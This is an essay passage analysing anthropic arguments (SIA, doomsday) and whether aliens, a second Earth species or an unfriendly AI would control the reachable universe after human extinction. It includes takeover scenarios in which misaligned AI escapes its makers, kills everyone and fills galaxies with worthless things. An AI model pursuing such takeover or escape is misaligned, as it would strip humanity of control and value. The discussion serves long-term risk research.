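Olson and Ord treat every power of ten for γ as equally likely across an enormous range. After they average over γ, the SIA update takes a very simple form:

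P(q) becomes P(q)/q, and P(v) becomes P(v)/v³

with both rescaled to add up to 100%. Today's date drops out of the result, so knowing it does not rescue us in this model.

The average value of q after the update is 1 divided by the starting average of 1/q. Very low values therefore have a large effect even when they seem unlikely:

| Starting view of the chance that civilisations like ours expand | Starting average | Average after the update |
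|---|---|---|
| Certainly 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% or 90%, equally likely | 50% | 18% |
| 1% or 99%, equally likely | 50% | 2% |
| 99% sure that it is 50%, with a 1% chance that it is one in a million | 49.5% | 0.01% |

Four people who start near 50% can end up at 50%, 18%, 2% or 0.01%. The model gives a rule for revising an opinion about q, but the result depends mostly on the most pessimistic possibility that a person was willing to consider. The model also produces no update for anyone certain that expansion almost never happens or is extremely slow. The same is true for anyone sure that human-stage civilisations are very rare, since expanding ones would then take up too little space to affect where we find ourselves.

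#### What a search could change

An empty sky is evidence against slow expansion, as in Hanson and colleagues' model, so a search of the sky can reverse SIA's update towards slower speeds. If expansion speeds of 0.1 and 0.9 times the speed of light start out equally likely, SIA makes the lower one 99.9% likely. Finding no expanding civilisations in a thorough survey of 30% of the sky would lower that to 73%, and finding none in a perfect survey of the whole sky would return it to 50%.

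A survey that finds no alien civilisations does not change the estimate of q. The number of visible civilisations depends on γ multiplied by q. Under SIA, low values of q are paired with high values of γ, so we should expect to see the same number of expanding civilisations whatever q is.

Olson and Ord conclude that SIA raises every independent risk that all civilisations face on the way to expansion. Unfriendly AI that expands is an exception, because q counts any expansion from a civilisation's home, whoever controls it. Suppose someone starts with a 30% chance of an expanding friendly AI, a 20% chance of an expanding unfriendly AI and a 50% chance of no expansion. If the second row of the table applies, and the split between the two AI outcomes does not depend on q, the figures become 10.8%, 7.2% and 82%. Both AI outcomes become less likely, but friendly AI remains 1.5 times as likely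 as unfriendly AI.

Besides extinction, the 82% includes civilisations that choose to stay at home and unfriendly AIs that take lasting control of one planet and never leave it.

### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument needs no aliens. It uses birth rank, a person's place in the order of all human births, as evidence about how many people will ever live. Under SSA, if N people will ever live, the chance of having any particular rank r is 1/N. Bayes' rule then gives

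P(N, given rank r) is proportional to P(N) × 1/N, for N of at least r

so a future with a thousand times as many people becomes a thousand times less likely relative to its starting chance.

Bailey puts our birth rank at about 60 billion and starts with even odds between two totals for the number of people who will ever live, 100 billion and 10¹⁸. He calculates that our birth rank lowers the chance of the larger total to about 0.1%, but he uses 10¹⁴ in the calculation instead of 10¹⁸. With 10¹⁸, the chance is 1 in 10 million.

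The doomsday argument can also be made without two fixed totals. Someone drawn at random has a 95% chance of not being among the first 5% of people, so the total should be less than 20 times the number born so far, according to *Will an AGI ASI adopt the doomsday argument*. With 60 billion births so far, the limit is 1.2 trillion, which humanity would take nearly 9,000 years to reach at about 130 million births a year. The same rule gives an 18% chance that births stop within a century, but only for someone who knows nothing else about the future.

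SIA cancels the doomsday argument by multiplying each world's weight by N, which turns P(N) × 1/N back into P(N), the starting probability. It does not cancel Grace's argument, because a late filter increases the number of civilisations at our stage, not just the number of people who live later. *SIA and the two dimensional doomsday argument* discusses this difference and adds that SSA gives a similar doomsday result with or without a filter.

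#### Extinction or replacement by AI

A low number of future humans does not have to mean that nothing replaces us. Suppose non-AI extinction, unfriendly AI and friendly AI are equally likely at first. In the first two futures 100 billion humans ever live, and in the third 100 trillion do. The unfriendly AI creates 100 trillion conscious AI minds after killing everyone. The doomsday argument then gives:

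| Rule | Non-AI extinction | Unfriendly AI | Friendly AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA, counting only humans | 50% | 50% | 0.05% |
| SSA, counting humans and AI minds | 99.8% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| SIA | 33% | 33% | 33% |

The result depends on which minds belong in the reference class. If only humans count, the argument gives no reason to think extinction more or less likely than replacement by AI. If AI minds also count, it favours a future in which nobody comes after us. An unfriendly AI without conscious minds would be as likely as extinction under both versions of the self-sampling assumption (SSA).

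SSA's estimate of extinction risk also depends on how large the best future could be. Someone might give a 1% chance to extinction by 2100, with 70 billion humans ever born, and a 99% chance to a future with 100 trillion. SSA would raise the 1% to about 94%. If the larger future contained more people, the figure would be even closer to 100%, although nothing about war, disease or AI had changed.

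### How far the comparison should move

These arguments should change forecasts to 2100 very little. A late filter could act at any time before expansion into space, which might be thousands of years away, so it would not imply a high risk this century. The doomsday argument bears on timing, but its effect on risk estimates ranges from mild to overwhelming depending on assumptions that no observation can check. Tests of AI systems and research on pathogens provide much more direct evidence about the coming decades.

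The long-run comparison should move somewhat more. Without SIA or SSA, the shift should be roughly the size of the change from 50% to 53% in the earlier example. If all the ways of failing to expand became proportionally more likely, a 10% chance of non-AI extinction would rise to about 10.5%. Most of that increase should come from human-made causes, because the human survival record tightly limits natural risk.

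Someone who fully accepts SIA should shift much more probability from expanding AI, whether friendly or unfriendly, to extinction, staying at home or an AI that never leaves its planet. But SIA also has the strange consequences that Bostrom and the simulation objection describe, so full confidence in it is hard to justify. The arguments about the empty sky give no reason to change the ratio of friendly to unfriendly AI among the AIs that expand. That ratio still depends on whether people can solve alignment.

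## Who would control the reachable universe if humanity died out

If humanity died out, the galaxies it could have settled would still be there, and somebody else might settle them. For this reason, Brauner and Grosse-Holz measure the loss from human extinction, in simplified form, as

value of human expansion − p × value of expansion by a successor

where p is the chance that a successor eventually colonises space. They suggest lowering p to allow for late starters, which reach less territory. The two values depend on the aims of whoever expands, but p depends on who could replace us and how soon.

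If humanity died out from a cause other than AI, another intelligent species on Earth or an expanding alien civilisation could take control of the reachable universe. It might also remain under no one's control.

### Another intelligent species on Earth

Most causes of human extinction would leave many other animals alive. Brauner and Grosse-Holz list misaligned AI, some forms of nanotechnology and some cosmic catastrophes as exceptions. Mirror bacteria might be another, since they could infect animals and plants as well as people. But if a virus wiped out humanity, evolution would have about a billion years to produce another technological species before the Sun became too bright for complex life. That is several hundred times as long as the genus *Homo* has existed.

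Whether a billion years is enough for a second technological species to appear depends on how rare the step from clever animals to technology is. If the step takes 500 million years on average, with a constant chance each year, the probability is 86%. If the average is 10 billion years, the probability is about 10%, and at 100 billion years it is 1%. We can't settle which average is right from the fact that humans evolved, because anyone able to ask the question must live on a planet where the step happened.

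In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett, 2025), Andreas Mogensen of the University of Oxford doubted that another intelligent species would evolve on Earth after humanity. Eyes and wings have evolved several times independently, but Mogensen found it reasonably plausible that human-like culture, in which each generation builds on earlier inventions, is not a trait that evolves repeatedly. He therefore suggested that an engineered pandemic might be the main way for all intelligent life from Earth to end.

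Maxime Riché, a researcher who asked the panel questions, is more optimistic about a second species. He considers it plausible that life tends to evolve greater intelligence over time. If so, human extinction would mainly delay the settlement of space.

MacAskill distinguished human extinction from "total extinction", in which no intelligent life from Earth remains. He guessed that there was a 1–5% chance of passing the point of no return towards total extinction this century. In his example, a catastrophe kills humans and most other mammals, and no technological species ever evolves again. Another participant put the chance of total extinction this century far below 1%, because AI systems that outlived humanity would count as survivors.

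The longer a successor took to set out, the less of the universe it could reach, because expansion keeps carrying galaxies out of range. A civilisation that set out 10 billion years from now could reach only 15% of the volume that we can reach. If the reachable volume shrinks at a constant percentage rate, a species that set out in a billion years could still reach about 83% of it.

The delay matters more if aliens are already expanding. In the model by Hanson and colleagues, Earth's descendants would meet aliens in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. A species that took another 800 million years to evolve might find the neighbouring galaxies occupied, or aliens might reach Earth first.

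### How much aliens would take

Lukas Finnveden estimated in 2019 how much of the reachable universe aliens would take. He combined SIA with the fact that no alien civilisation seems to have reached our galaxy.

He first counted the planets from which aliens could have come. He modelled when Earth-like planets formed and assumed that a civilisation takes between 2 and 8 billion years to appear on one, most often about 4.55 billion, as on Earth. Its probes then travel at 80% of the speed of light. On these assumptions, about 1.74 × 10¹⁶ planets are old enough and close enough for an expanding civilisation from any of them to be here by now. If each planet has a chance f of producing one, the chance that none has arrived is

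(1 − f)ᴺ ≈ e^(−fN), where N = 1.74 × 10¹⁶

This almost rules out any f above 10⁻¹⁵.

SIA pushes in the other direction. If a fixed share of civilisations expand, doubling f means doubling the number of civilisations like ours, so SIA doubles the weight of that possibility. If all powers of ten for f are about equally likely at first, the weight of each value is then proportional to

f × e^(−fN)

which is highest when f = 1/N, or one expanding civilisation for every 17 million billion planets. Finnveden's median for f is slightly lower, at 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷. With that value, there is about an even chance that our galaxy would still be untouched today.

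His starting view of how easily life begins hardly affects the result. He deliberately chose a pessimistic one, with a median of one origin of life per 10¹⁰⁰ planets. When he raised that median to one per planet, the median for f rose only from 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁷.

Finally, he simulated how civilisations would spread through a region with a radius of 40 billion light years. The region contains about 400 billion galaxies, so he used 100,000 random points to represent them. Civilisations appeared at random and expanded in every direction, and the first to reach a point kept it. He compared their arrival times with those of probes leaving Earth now.

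With the median value of f, Earth's probes arrive first in 0.5% of the space they can reach. The average over all values of f is about 5%, because Earth gets a much larger share if civilisations are rarer. On average, aliens would therefore already hold about 95% of the reachable universe when Earth's descendants arrived.

If humanity died out, aliens would eventually reach 64% of the remaining 5% as well. The whole region then divides as follows:

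| Part of the reachable universe | Average share |
|---|---|
| Aliens arrive before Earth's descendants could | 95% |
| Earth's descendants could arrive first, but aliens would come later | 3.2% |
| Nobody except Earth's descendants would ever arrive | 1.8% |

Finnveden writes in his opening summary that aliens would reach "around 70%" of the 5%, but his detailed results give 64%. He does not explain the difference. Riché uses the 64%, so his figure and Finnveden's 70% come from the same calculation.

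The share that aliens would recover depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | Share of Earth's 5% that aliens would later reach |
|---|---|
| Main calculation | 64% |
| Planets and civilisations appear unusually early | 49% |
| Planets and civilisations appear unusually late | 81% |
| Probes start at 80% of the speed of light and never speed up again | 51% |
| Aliens are visible from afar and travel at half the speed of light | 56% |

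In the main calculation, probes regularly return to full speed after cosmic expansion has slowed them. Their speed then makes no difference to the result, because two effects cancel. Probes ten times as fast could have reached us from a thousand times as many planets, so their absence lowers the estimate of f a thousandfold, but they could also cover a thousand times the volume in the future.

Finnveden had little confidence in the exact value of f, but was fairly confident that aliens would recover between 30% and 95% of humanity's share.

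Finnveden's calculation also assumes that at least 1 in 10,000 civilisations like ours eventually expands, but SIA favours worlds where almost none do, as Katja Grace's argument about a late filter showed. He excluded those worlds because people in them could do little to affect distant galaxies. That is reasonable when choosing what to work on, but a forecast has to include them, and in many of them the reachable universe stays empty whether or not humanity dies out. So even for someone who accepts SIA, the 95% estimate applies only to worlds where expansion is feasible.

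### What an unfriendly AI would change

A virus that killed everyone would leave humanity's share of the universe open to others. An unfriendly AI would probably take that share for itself, since its reasons for taking Earth's resources would apply to other galaxies too. It could also prevent another intelligent species from evolving on Earth.

However, the AI could easily exclude only those who arrived after it. Suppose that whoever reaches a region first keeps it, and no second species evolves on Earth. Finnveden's averages then give the middle column below:

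| What ends or settles the human era | Aliens are common | Nobody else is within reach |
|---|---|---|
| Non-AI extinction | Aliens 98.2%, empty 1.8% | Empty 100% |
| Unfriendly AI that expands | Aliens 95%, the AI 5% | The AI 100% |
| Friendly AI that expands | Aliens 95%, the AI and the people it serves 5% | The AI and the people it serves 100% |

If aliens are common, whether humanity builds an unfriendly AI or goes extinct from a non-AI cause affects who controls just 5% of the reachable universe. Without the AI, most of that 5% would go to aliens. If we are alone, it affects the whole reachable universe, because the AI would fill space that would otherwise stay empty.

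The middle column would be different if civilisations took territory from each other. Finnveden mentions that Phil Torres expects most civilisations to attack their neighbours for fear of being attacked first. Anders Sandberg suggests that a defender might be able to destroy everything an invader wanted, which would remove the incentive to attack. If Torres is right, arriving first would matter less, and the AI's share could end up above or below 5%.

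An unfriendly AI might also take lasting control of the Earth but never expand beyond it. Aliens could then still settle the other galaxies, just as they could after an extinction not caused by AI.

### How much of humanity's share others would recover

In 2025, Riché published two estimates of how much of the territory humanity would have taken is claimed by other expanding civilisations if humanity never expands. His conservative estimate is Finnveden's 64%, and his best guess is 84%. He got the 84% from Cook's model by measuring areas on one of Cook's graphs. Reading the same graph by eye gave him about 82%.

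For both figures, Riché weights each possible world by its probability and by how much a decision made here would matter if that world were real, so neither figure is the probability that aliens will replace us. The weights depend on a dispute in decision theory.

#### Causal and evidential decision theory

Under causal decision theory, people should choose the action whose effects they expect to be best. Under evidential decision theory, they should choose the action that would lead them to expect the best outcome overall if they learned they had taken it, counting even things the action does not cause.

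Causal and evidential decision theory can disagree when someone has an exact copy. If the universe is large enough, other planets may contain people identical to us who have the same evidence and face the same choices. Their decisions will match ours. A causal decision theorist ignores these copies because nothing we do can affect them, while an evidential decision theorist counts them because our choice of an action is evidence that every copy chooses it too.

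Crowded worlds contain more copies, so they get more weight under evidential decision theory. Suppose that two worlds are equally likely:

- In the empty world, there is one Earth. Its descendants could take the whole region they can reach, and nobody else would take any of it if they died out.
- In the crowded world, there are 1,000 copies of Earth. Each copy's descendants could take 5% of the region they can reach, and others would recover 90% of that share.

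Under causal decision theory, only one Earth counts in each world. The territory at stake is 1 in the empty world and 0.05 in the crowded one, so the crowded world gets 4.8% of the weight. On average, others recover 4.8% × 90%, or about 4%, of the territory at stake.

Under evidential decision theory, all 1,000 copies count, so the territory at stake in the crowded world is 1,000 × 0.05 = 50. That world therefore gets 98% of the weight, and the average recovery is about 88%. Both calculations gave each world a probability of 50%, and weighting the worlds by those probabilities alone would give an average recovery of 45%.

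#### Why the result nearly disappears

Riché's estimates show the same pattern:

| Weight given to each world, besides its probability | Recovery using Finnveden's model | Recovery using Cook's model |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copies and the territory each one could take (evidential) | 64% | 84% |
| Exact copies only (SIA) | Probably slightly above 64% | 90% |
| No copies (causal) | At most 1% | At most 50% |

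The last row gives rough limits, which are the chances, before any SIA update, that the reachable region would contain at least about three expanding civilisations. Riché expects the causal figures to be even lower once he accounts for territory, because humanity could take the most territory in worlds where it is alone.

Finnveden chose a pessimistic starting view about life to show that SIA would overwhelm it, so the 1% is not a serious estimate of how common aliens are. Without SIA or evidential decision theory, that starting view almost entirely determines the answer. The limit of 50% from Cook's model is more informative, and it is consistent with others recovering a substantial part of humanity's share.

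A causal decision theorist who accepts SIA can still get 64% or 84%. SIA multiplies the probability of each world by the number of copies, while evidential decision theory multiplies the importance of a decision by the same number, so the product of probability and importance is the same either way. Finnveden prefers to count the copies when making decisions and not when forming beliefs. Someone who wants to know who will probably control the universe still has to decide whether to accept SIA, because a decision theory doesn't determine how likely each outcome is.

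Riché argues that even a person who is unsure between the two decision theories should mostly follow the evidential one, because copies make the stakes so much larger under that theory. He concedes that this argument is not fully rigorous. The same reasoning would also favor almost any theory that implied enormous numbers of people were at stake. Exact copies may not exist if the universe is finite and its starting conditions could vary continuously.

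The 84% may be too high, because aliens might arrive up to 40 billion years after humanity would have, and many stars would burn out in the meantime. Riché's speculative correction for this lowers the figure to 79%. A second intelligent species on Earth would raise the figure, and could do so even if there were no aliens.

### If nobody else is within reach

If no second species on Earth takes humanity's place, others can use humanity's share of the reachable universe only if another expanding civilisation exists within reach. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord estimate a 38% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. The chance that we are alone in the smaller region we could reach must be at least as high. Their estimate doesn't use SIA or count copies of us, which is the main reason it gives a much higher probability that we are alone than Finnveden's calculation does.

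If the 38% estimate is right, at least 38% of the territory that humanity would have settled would stay empty after its extinction. The possibility of alien successors could then reduce the expected loss of settled territory by at most a factor of 2.6. Later attempts to reproduce the estimate gave 26%, which would raise that limit to 3.8.

MacAskill gives more weight to the possibility that others would take our place. In Tremlett's symposium, he told Riché that he had for some time seen it as a reason to favour improving the long-run future over preventing total extinction. He thought it would reduce the value of preventing extinction by at most a factor of ten, and Riché agreed.

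Riché's best guess implies a smaller reduction. If others recovered 84% of humanity's share and used it equally well, preventing extinction would be worth 16%, or about a sixth, of what it would be worth if the territory stayed empty. The value would fall by more than a factor of ten only if the universe were even more crowded than he expects, perhaps because intelligent life can evolve around small, long-lived stars, or if a second technological species appeared on Earth soon after humanity died out.

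## How an alien AI's aims would compare with ours

If aliens would settle 84% of the territory that an extinct humanity left empty, the value of preventing extinction depends on how well they would use it. Suppose that aliens would create a fraction r of the value that humanity's descendants would create from the same amount of space. Preventing extinction would then be worth

1 − 0.84r

times as much as in an empty universe. This is 16% if r is 1, 58% if r is one half, and 92% if r is one tenth. If alien futures were worse than empty space, r would be negative and the result would exceed 100%.

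If the aliens still control their AI, its aims would come from their evolution and culture. If they have lost control of it, its aims would be whatever its training happened to produce, so even a kind species could create machines that fill galaxies with something worthless.

### The estimates by Soares and Bensinger

Soares and Bensinger (2022), in *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, give estimates that cover both cases. Bensinger defined seven grades for how well the future of the reachable universe could go, leaving out any parts that advanced aliens defend:

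| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value |
| Weak utopia | Less than that, but at least as good as filling the region with glorious, merely human civilisations |
| Pretty good | Less than that, but at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
| Conscious "meh" | Less than that, but no worse than an empty universe, with plenty of conscious experience |
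| Unconscious "meh" | The same, but with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible |

Soares then gave odds for each grade in four scenarios. In the alien scenario, a random species that has solved its own alignment problem takes over tomorrow. Its odds, from strong utopia down to weak dystopia, are 1 : 1 : 40 : 20 : 25 : 5. These add up to 92, so a "pretty good" future has a chance of 40/92, or 43%. The same conversion for all four scenarios gives:

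| Grade | Friendly AI | Humans who never build superintelligent AI | Aliens with AI that serves them | Unfriendly AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | About 100% | 3% | 1% | Under 0.5% |
| Weak utopia | Under 0.5% | 15% | 1% | Under 0.5% |
| Pretty good | Under 0.5% | 21% | 43% | Under 0.5% |
| Conscious "meh" | Under 0.5% | 15% | 22% | 10% |
| Unconscious "meh" | Under 0.5% | 42% | 27% | 90% |
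| Weak dystopia | Under 0.5% | 3% | 5% | Under 0.5% |
| Strong dystopia | Under 0.5% | Under 0.5% | Under 0.5% | Under 0.5% |

Soares called these numbers rough, unstable and off the cuff, and said they did not come from a model. As one reader complained, the column for friendly AI is also close to true by definition, because it assumes people have solved every problem of aiming AI at what they would ideally want. Another reader roughly halved the chance of a good outcome because they thought people might solve alignment and still deploy their AI systems unwisely, each pursuing short-term interests.

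The percentages can mislead because the grades are not equally spaced. Soares thinks even a future run by humans without superintelligent AI would be orders of magnitude worse than the best one. Suppose a "pretty good" future is worth a thousandth of the best. The aliens' 43% chance of it then contributes about 0.04% of the best possible value, while their 1% chance of a strong utopia contributes about 1%. The smallest percentages may therefore matter most. For unfriendly AI, the chance of a strong utopia could be anything below 0.5%, so it could be nearly half the aliens' chance or a millionth of it. Soares suspects that unfriendly AI would produce far less value than aliens would, but the percentages alone don't show how much less.

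### If humanity never built superintelligent AI

Soares finds it implausible that humanity would never build superintelligent AI. To make the scenario possible, he imagines that we live in a simulation whose operators keep blocking the technology.

He gives 4-to-1 odds that such a humanity would eventually lose the reachable universe to someone more intelligent. Evolved aliens would displace it in 50% of cases and misaligned alien-built AI in 30%. Humans would stay in control in the other 20%, with an 82% chance of at least a weak utopia.

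These three cases produce the second column of the table. The chance of at least a "pretty good" future is about 85% if humans keep control, 46% if evolved aliens take over and almost zero if a misaligned AI does, so the overall chance is

0.2 × 85% + 0.5 × 46% + 0.3 × 0% ≈ 40%

More than half of that 40% comes from aliens, but nearly all the utopias come from humans who stay in control. The calculation matches the published odds if it assumes that a misaligned alien AI has the same prospects as a misaligned human-built one, but that assumption is questionable.

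The 80% chance of displacement also depends on how common aliens are. Under SSA and Cook's balanced starting view, the chance that expanding aliens exist within reach was only about 15%. Replacing Soares's 80% with this figure would raise the chance of at least a "pretty good" future from 40% to about 76%.

One reader doubted that aliens would win, because humans could have hundreds of millions of years before meeting any and might become slightly more intelligent with each generation until they reached the limits of technology. A reply under the essay agreed that humans would reach the limits of what they could understand, but argued that a brain the size of Jupiter could invent far more. Humans who improved much more slowly might still be defenceless against such a mind.

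### How often an alien AI would have escaped

Soares guesses that a third of technologically advanced species accidentally destroy themselves with misaligned AI. He considers alignment hard but not extremely hard, and expects some species to be more intelligent or better coordinated than humans when they face it. A species with a hive mind, for instance, would not have to race against itself. He was inclined to guess lower, but humans, the only such species we know of, seem to him determined to destroy themselves.

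If a third of arriving alien AIs have escaped their makers, Soares's figures imply:

| Who takes over | At least "pretty good" | Between empty and "pretty good" | Worse than empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien AI that serves its makers | 46% | 49% | 5% |
| Alien AI that escaped its makers | Almost 0% | Almost 100% | Almost 0% |
| Alien AI of either kind | 30% | 66% | 4% |

The 30% chance of at least a "pretty good" future would fall to about 10% if alien species lost control of their AI 77% of the time, which is Soares's lower limit for humanity's chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070. Humanity is the only technological species anyone has observed, so it is hard to see why the typical alien species should be so much more competent than humans at alignment.

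A reader made a similar objection, adding that many species would destroy themselves through war or disease before they built advanced AI. That would make alien AIs rarer, but it would not change the share of them that had escaped, because a species that dies out before building AI sends no AI into space.

### Whether evolved minds are closer to ours

Soares's figures for aliens and unfriendly AI differ because he assumes that an evolved mind is likely to share more of our concerns than a trained one. Evolution favors animals that leave descendants over many generations. In humans, love of children, loyalty and curiosity are by-products of this, and another species might have something similar. Developers instead reward whatever makes an AI capable soonest, and Soares thinks the by-products of that are less likely to include anything people care about.

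He adds that evolution has to pass its designs through genes, which hold far less information than the brains they help build, and that aliens probably also faced the pressures of living in societies. AI training need not reproduce either condition. But he admits that he is generalising from one example, and that he could easily be wrong to guess that aliens would do better than an AI that makes paperclips.

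The premise looks weaker for AI systems that learn from people. Soares and Bensinger compare evolution with training an AI to be good at games that require intelligence. But today's leading models learn from enormous amounts of human writing that an alien would not have encountered, including writing about friendship, fairness and pain.

An AI can understand human values without acting on them. One reader gave unfriendly AI a 30% chance of producing a weak dystopia, a 60% chance of an unconscious "meh" and a 10% chance of a conscious one. The reader reasoned that developers often train AI to predict humans, or to meet some other target that means something to people but is not quite what they value. An AI that pursued such a target to extremes might create distorted versions of things that matter. Bensinger replied that, among arrangements of matter that bear some relation to predicting humans,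 far more are unconscious than conscious.

His reply gives a good reason to expect most such futures to be empty, but not to put the chance of a dystopia below 0.5%. Training on human data probably makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely. It also makes an escaped AI built by humans different from one built by aliens. The alien-built AI would have been shaped by neither human evolution nor human writing, so it may have less in common with us than any other possible successor.

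### How shared concerns could make aliens worse

An alien species that shared some human concerns could also do more harm than a machine that shared none. A machine that fills space with molecular patterns creates nothing that people value, but it creates no suffering either. A species with feelings might build a civilisation full of joy or one full of slaves. Soares acknowledges this and gives aliens a 5% chance of a weak dystopia, but he still guesses that shared concerns do more good than harm on average.

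Whether an alien future is better than an empty one depends on how bad the bad cases are. On Soares's odds, an alien future has 42 chances of being at least "pretty good" for every 5 of being worse than nothing. If we ignore the outcomes in between, the average alien future is worse than an empty universe only if the average dystopia is more than 8.4 times as bad as the average good future is good. Someone who gives special weight to extreme suffering might think it is that bad.

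Such a person may also reject Soares's figure for unfriendly AI. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) warns that space colonisation by humans or misaligned AI could cause suffering on a cosmic scale, and that people often underestimate this risk. If the chance of such suffering were closer to 30% than to 0.5%, an unfriendly AI could be worse than both aliens and an empty universe.

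#### Aliens without consciousness

Soares thinks human consciousness may be an accident of our evolutionary history, and that many intelligent aliens may therefore lack it. He gives odds of between 1 to 2 and 1 to 3 that many, rather than few, advanced alien species are conscious. He also gives a one in four chance that his reasoning contains a huge mistake.

Soares imagines a machine that takes random actions and resets time unless a chosen result occurs, to show that powerful behaviour need not involve a mind. The machine would bring about a complicated result without any thought or feeling. A reader objected that it would more likely end up in a future where something had smashed the reset mechanism. Soares agreed that the mechanism would have to be practically invulnerable, which makes the example less realistic but does not affect his point about consciousness.

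He guesses that the most common aliens are unconscious but do something fascinating with their galaxies. He finds it plausible that people would, on reflection, strongly prefer such a universe to an empty one, though many readers will disagree. Suppose that only conscious lives have value and that a third of alien futures contain conscious lives. If those futures are no more likely than the others to be good, the 46% for aliens with loyal AI drops to about 15%.

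### Riché's similarity hypothesis

*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* (Riché, 2025) examines the claim that r is close to 1. Under what Riché calls the Civ-Similarity Hypothesis, humanity's future civilisation would create about as much value per unit of resources as other expanding civilisations. The hypothesis is about averages, so individual civilisations could still differ enormously.

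He starts from the principle of mediocrity, which assumes that we are typical unless we have evidence to the contrary. We know very little about how a species' character today affects what its descendants do with galaxies millions of years later. Perhaps also only certain kinds of species can expand, in which case those that succeed would resemble each other.

According to Riché, the hypothesis could fail if we knew both that humanity was unusual in some way and how this would affect the distant future. It could also fail for someone who values only one precise kind of future, if humans are much more likely than aliens to want that future and build an AI that pursues it.

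Soares's figures contradict the hypothesis unless humans are very bad at alignment. Assuming again that a third of arriving alien AIs have escaped, an alien future has about a 0.7% chance of being a strong utopia. If only strong utopias count and an AI expanding from Earth had a 20% chance of being friendly, r would be about 0.04, and preventing extinction would keep 97% of its usual value. With only a 1% chance of friendly AI, r would be about 0.7. The more pessimistic someone is about humans' ability to align AI, the less reason they have to prefer humanity to aliens. But people can try to improve humanity's chances, and they can't influence distant aliens.

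If the hypothesis is true and aliens would settle most of our territory anyway, Riché thinks people should put less effort into preventing extinction and more into ensuring that any AI that expands from Earth is aligned. He suggests giving early AI systems an aversion to colonising space, which people could remove once they knew they could correct the systems. A misaligned AI with this aversion would at least leave other galaxies to aliens who might use them better.

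### Whether humans are unusually compassionate

Evidence that humans are kinder than most intelligent species would count against the similarity hypothesis. In a 2015 passage that Riché quotes, Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering, suggests that if another species had taken our place on Earth, bonobos might have built a more compassionate civilisation than ours, but chimpanzees or killer whales might have built a much less compassionate one. He suspects that the typical replacement would be worse, because humans value compassion highly and a random species probably values something else more. Any species would tend to find others lacking if it judged them by the trait it valued most.

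Simon Knutsson suggested to Tomasik that a species would have to learn to cooperate before it could colonise space, and so might be more peaceful than we are. Tomasik replied that authoritarian rule or strong loyalty within a group could also stop a species from fighting itself, without making it kind to outsiders.

Soares attributes the breadth of human concern to three conditions: our ancestors' success depended on people outside their families, they could not calculate exactly which acts of kindness would pay off, and evolution did not have time to narrow their concern. A hive-mind species may not meet the first condition. The species most likely to keep control of its AI may therefore be one that cares little about outsiders, which is a reason to doubt that aliens who keep control of their AI are kind.

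Human history does not settle the matter either, and Anthony DiGiovanni, whom Riché also quotes, expects no robust conclusion from a single species. He points out that people have extended moral concern from their own tribes to other humans and partly to animals, but they have also committed genocide and expanded factory farming, and they show an unusual amount of planned aggression for a primate.

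Even if humans are unusually compassionate, their expansion might not reduce suffering. In *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, Tomasik (2011) argues that space colonisation would more likely increase total suffering than decrease it, even if human values guided it. One reason is that computer minds modelled on humans might suffer in ways we recognise, while alien ones might not.

#### Living beside aliens

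Soares guesses that most aliens would not be glad to find us. He expects many to be reluctant trading partners who would kill us if we were weaker, and fewer to be friendly. He does not expect war between aliens and humans with a friendly AI, because both would have reached the limits of technology and would get more from trade than from fighting.

Trade could make alien territory more valuable to humans. A reader suggested that humans might change the shape of some molecules in their computers to please an alien civilisation, which in return would redesign its own machines to be conscious. Each change could be trivial for the side making it and very valuable to the other. If humanity had died out, nobody would be there to ask for such a change, so the same aliens could produce a worse future than they would as our neighbours.

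Soares suspects that meeting aliens would be better than being alone, although humans would get less territory. A reader objected that humans who had the whole region to themselves could simulate evolution, choose the most interesting species that resulted and give them territory. The objection is strong because humans could then share the region without having to accept whichever neighbours evolution produced.

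### Whether intelligent species converge on the same values

Humanity's descendants and aliens might both use the universe well if thinking long enough about ethics leads everyone to the same answers. If moral truths are like mathematical ones, aliens could discover them as easily as people could. Practical pressures might also make values more similar, since any species that undertakes large projects has to reward cooperation and deal with cheats. But those pressures mainly favour fairness towards useful partners, and give a powerful species much less reason to care about a weak one.

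Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect that what people would want on reflection depends partly on human culture and the structure of the human brain, so they think humanity's descendants would probably share more of our considered values than aliens would. Soares similarly regards concern for all conscious beings as a human value, even though it covers far more than humans, and sees no reason to expect every intelligent species to share it.

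Tyler John, who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as tylermjohn, doubts that even humans will converge. After a decade in philosophy, he expects further thought to reveal more points on which people can disagree. He put the chance that people in general would come to share his exact values at roughly 2.4 in a million. Nearly all of this comes from multiplying four guesses:

- a 1 in 10,000 chance that some kind of moral or religious realism he does not understand is true
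- a 20% chance that the starting conditions would then allow people to converge
- a 30% chance that they would do so before other values became permanent
- a 40% chance that those values would strongly motivate them

The result is so low partly because John required agreement on his exact values. He accepted that people who share his broad theory might agree on the details, and guessed that they could then end up with about 1/600 of all resources.

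His view also weakens the contrast between humans and aliens. If a future designed by almost any other person would be nearly worthless to him, one designed by aliens could hardly be much worse. John praises how Carlsmith asks whether all people are like paperclip-making AIs relative to one another. Human descent matters little if all species would converge on the same values, or if every individual's values would diverge. It matters most if humans would largely agree with one another on reflection and aliens would not.

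Different values need not be worse, however. In comments that John reposted, Anders Sandberg suggested that the universe might contain kinds of value nobody has yet realised, just as consciousness and culture brought new kinds of value. Aliens might find some that humans would miss.

Any convergence would also need time. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* warns that particular values, institutions or distributions of power could become effectively permanent within our lifetimes. An AI that preserved its makers' current opinions could stop their moral progress, whether those makers were human or alien.

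### When an unaligned AI would be valuable

Paul Christiano has asked when an unaligned AI would itself be valuable. The answer depends partly on whether the AI has experiences that matter morally, and partly on what it does with the universe. What it does matters far more for the long-run future, because an unconscious AI that created thriving civilisations would add vastly more good lives than a happy AI that turned every galaxy into paperclips, which would add only its own.

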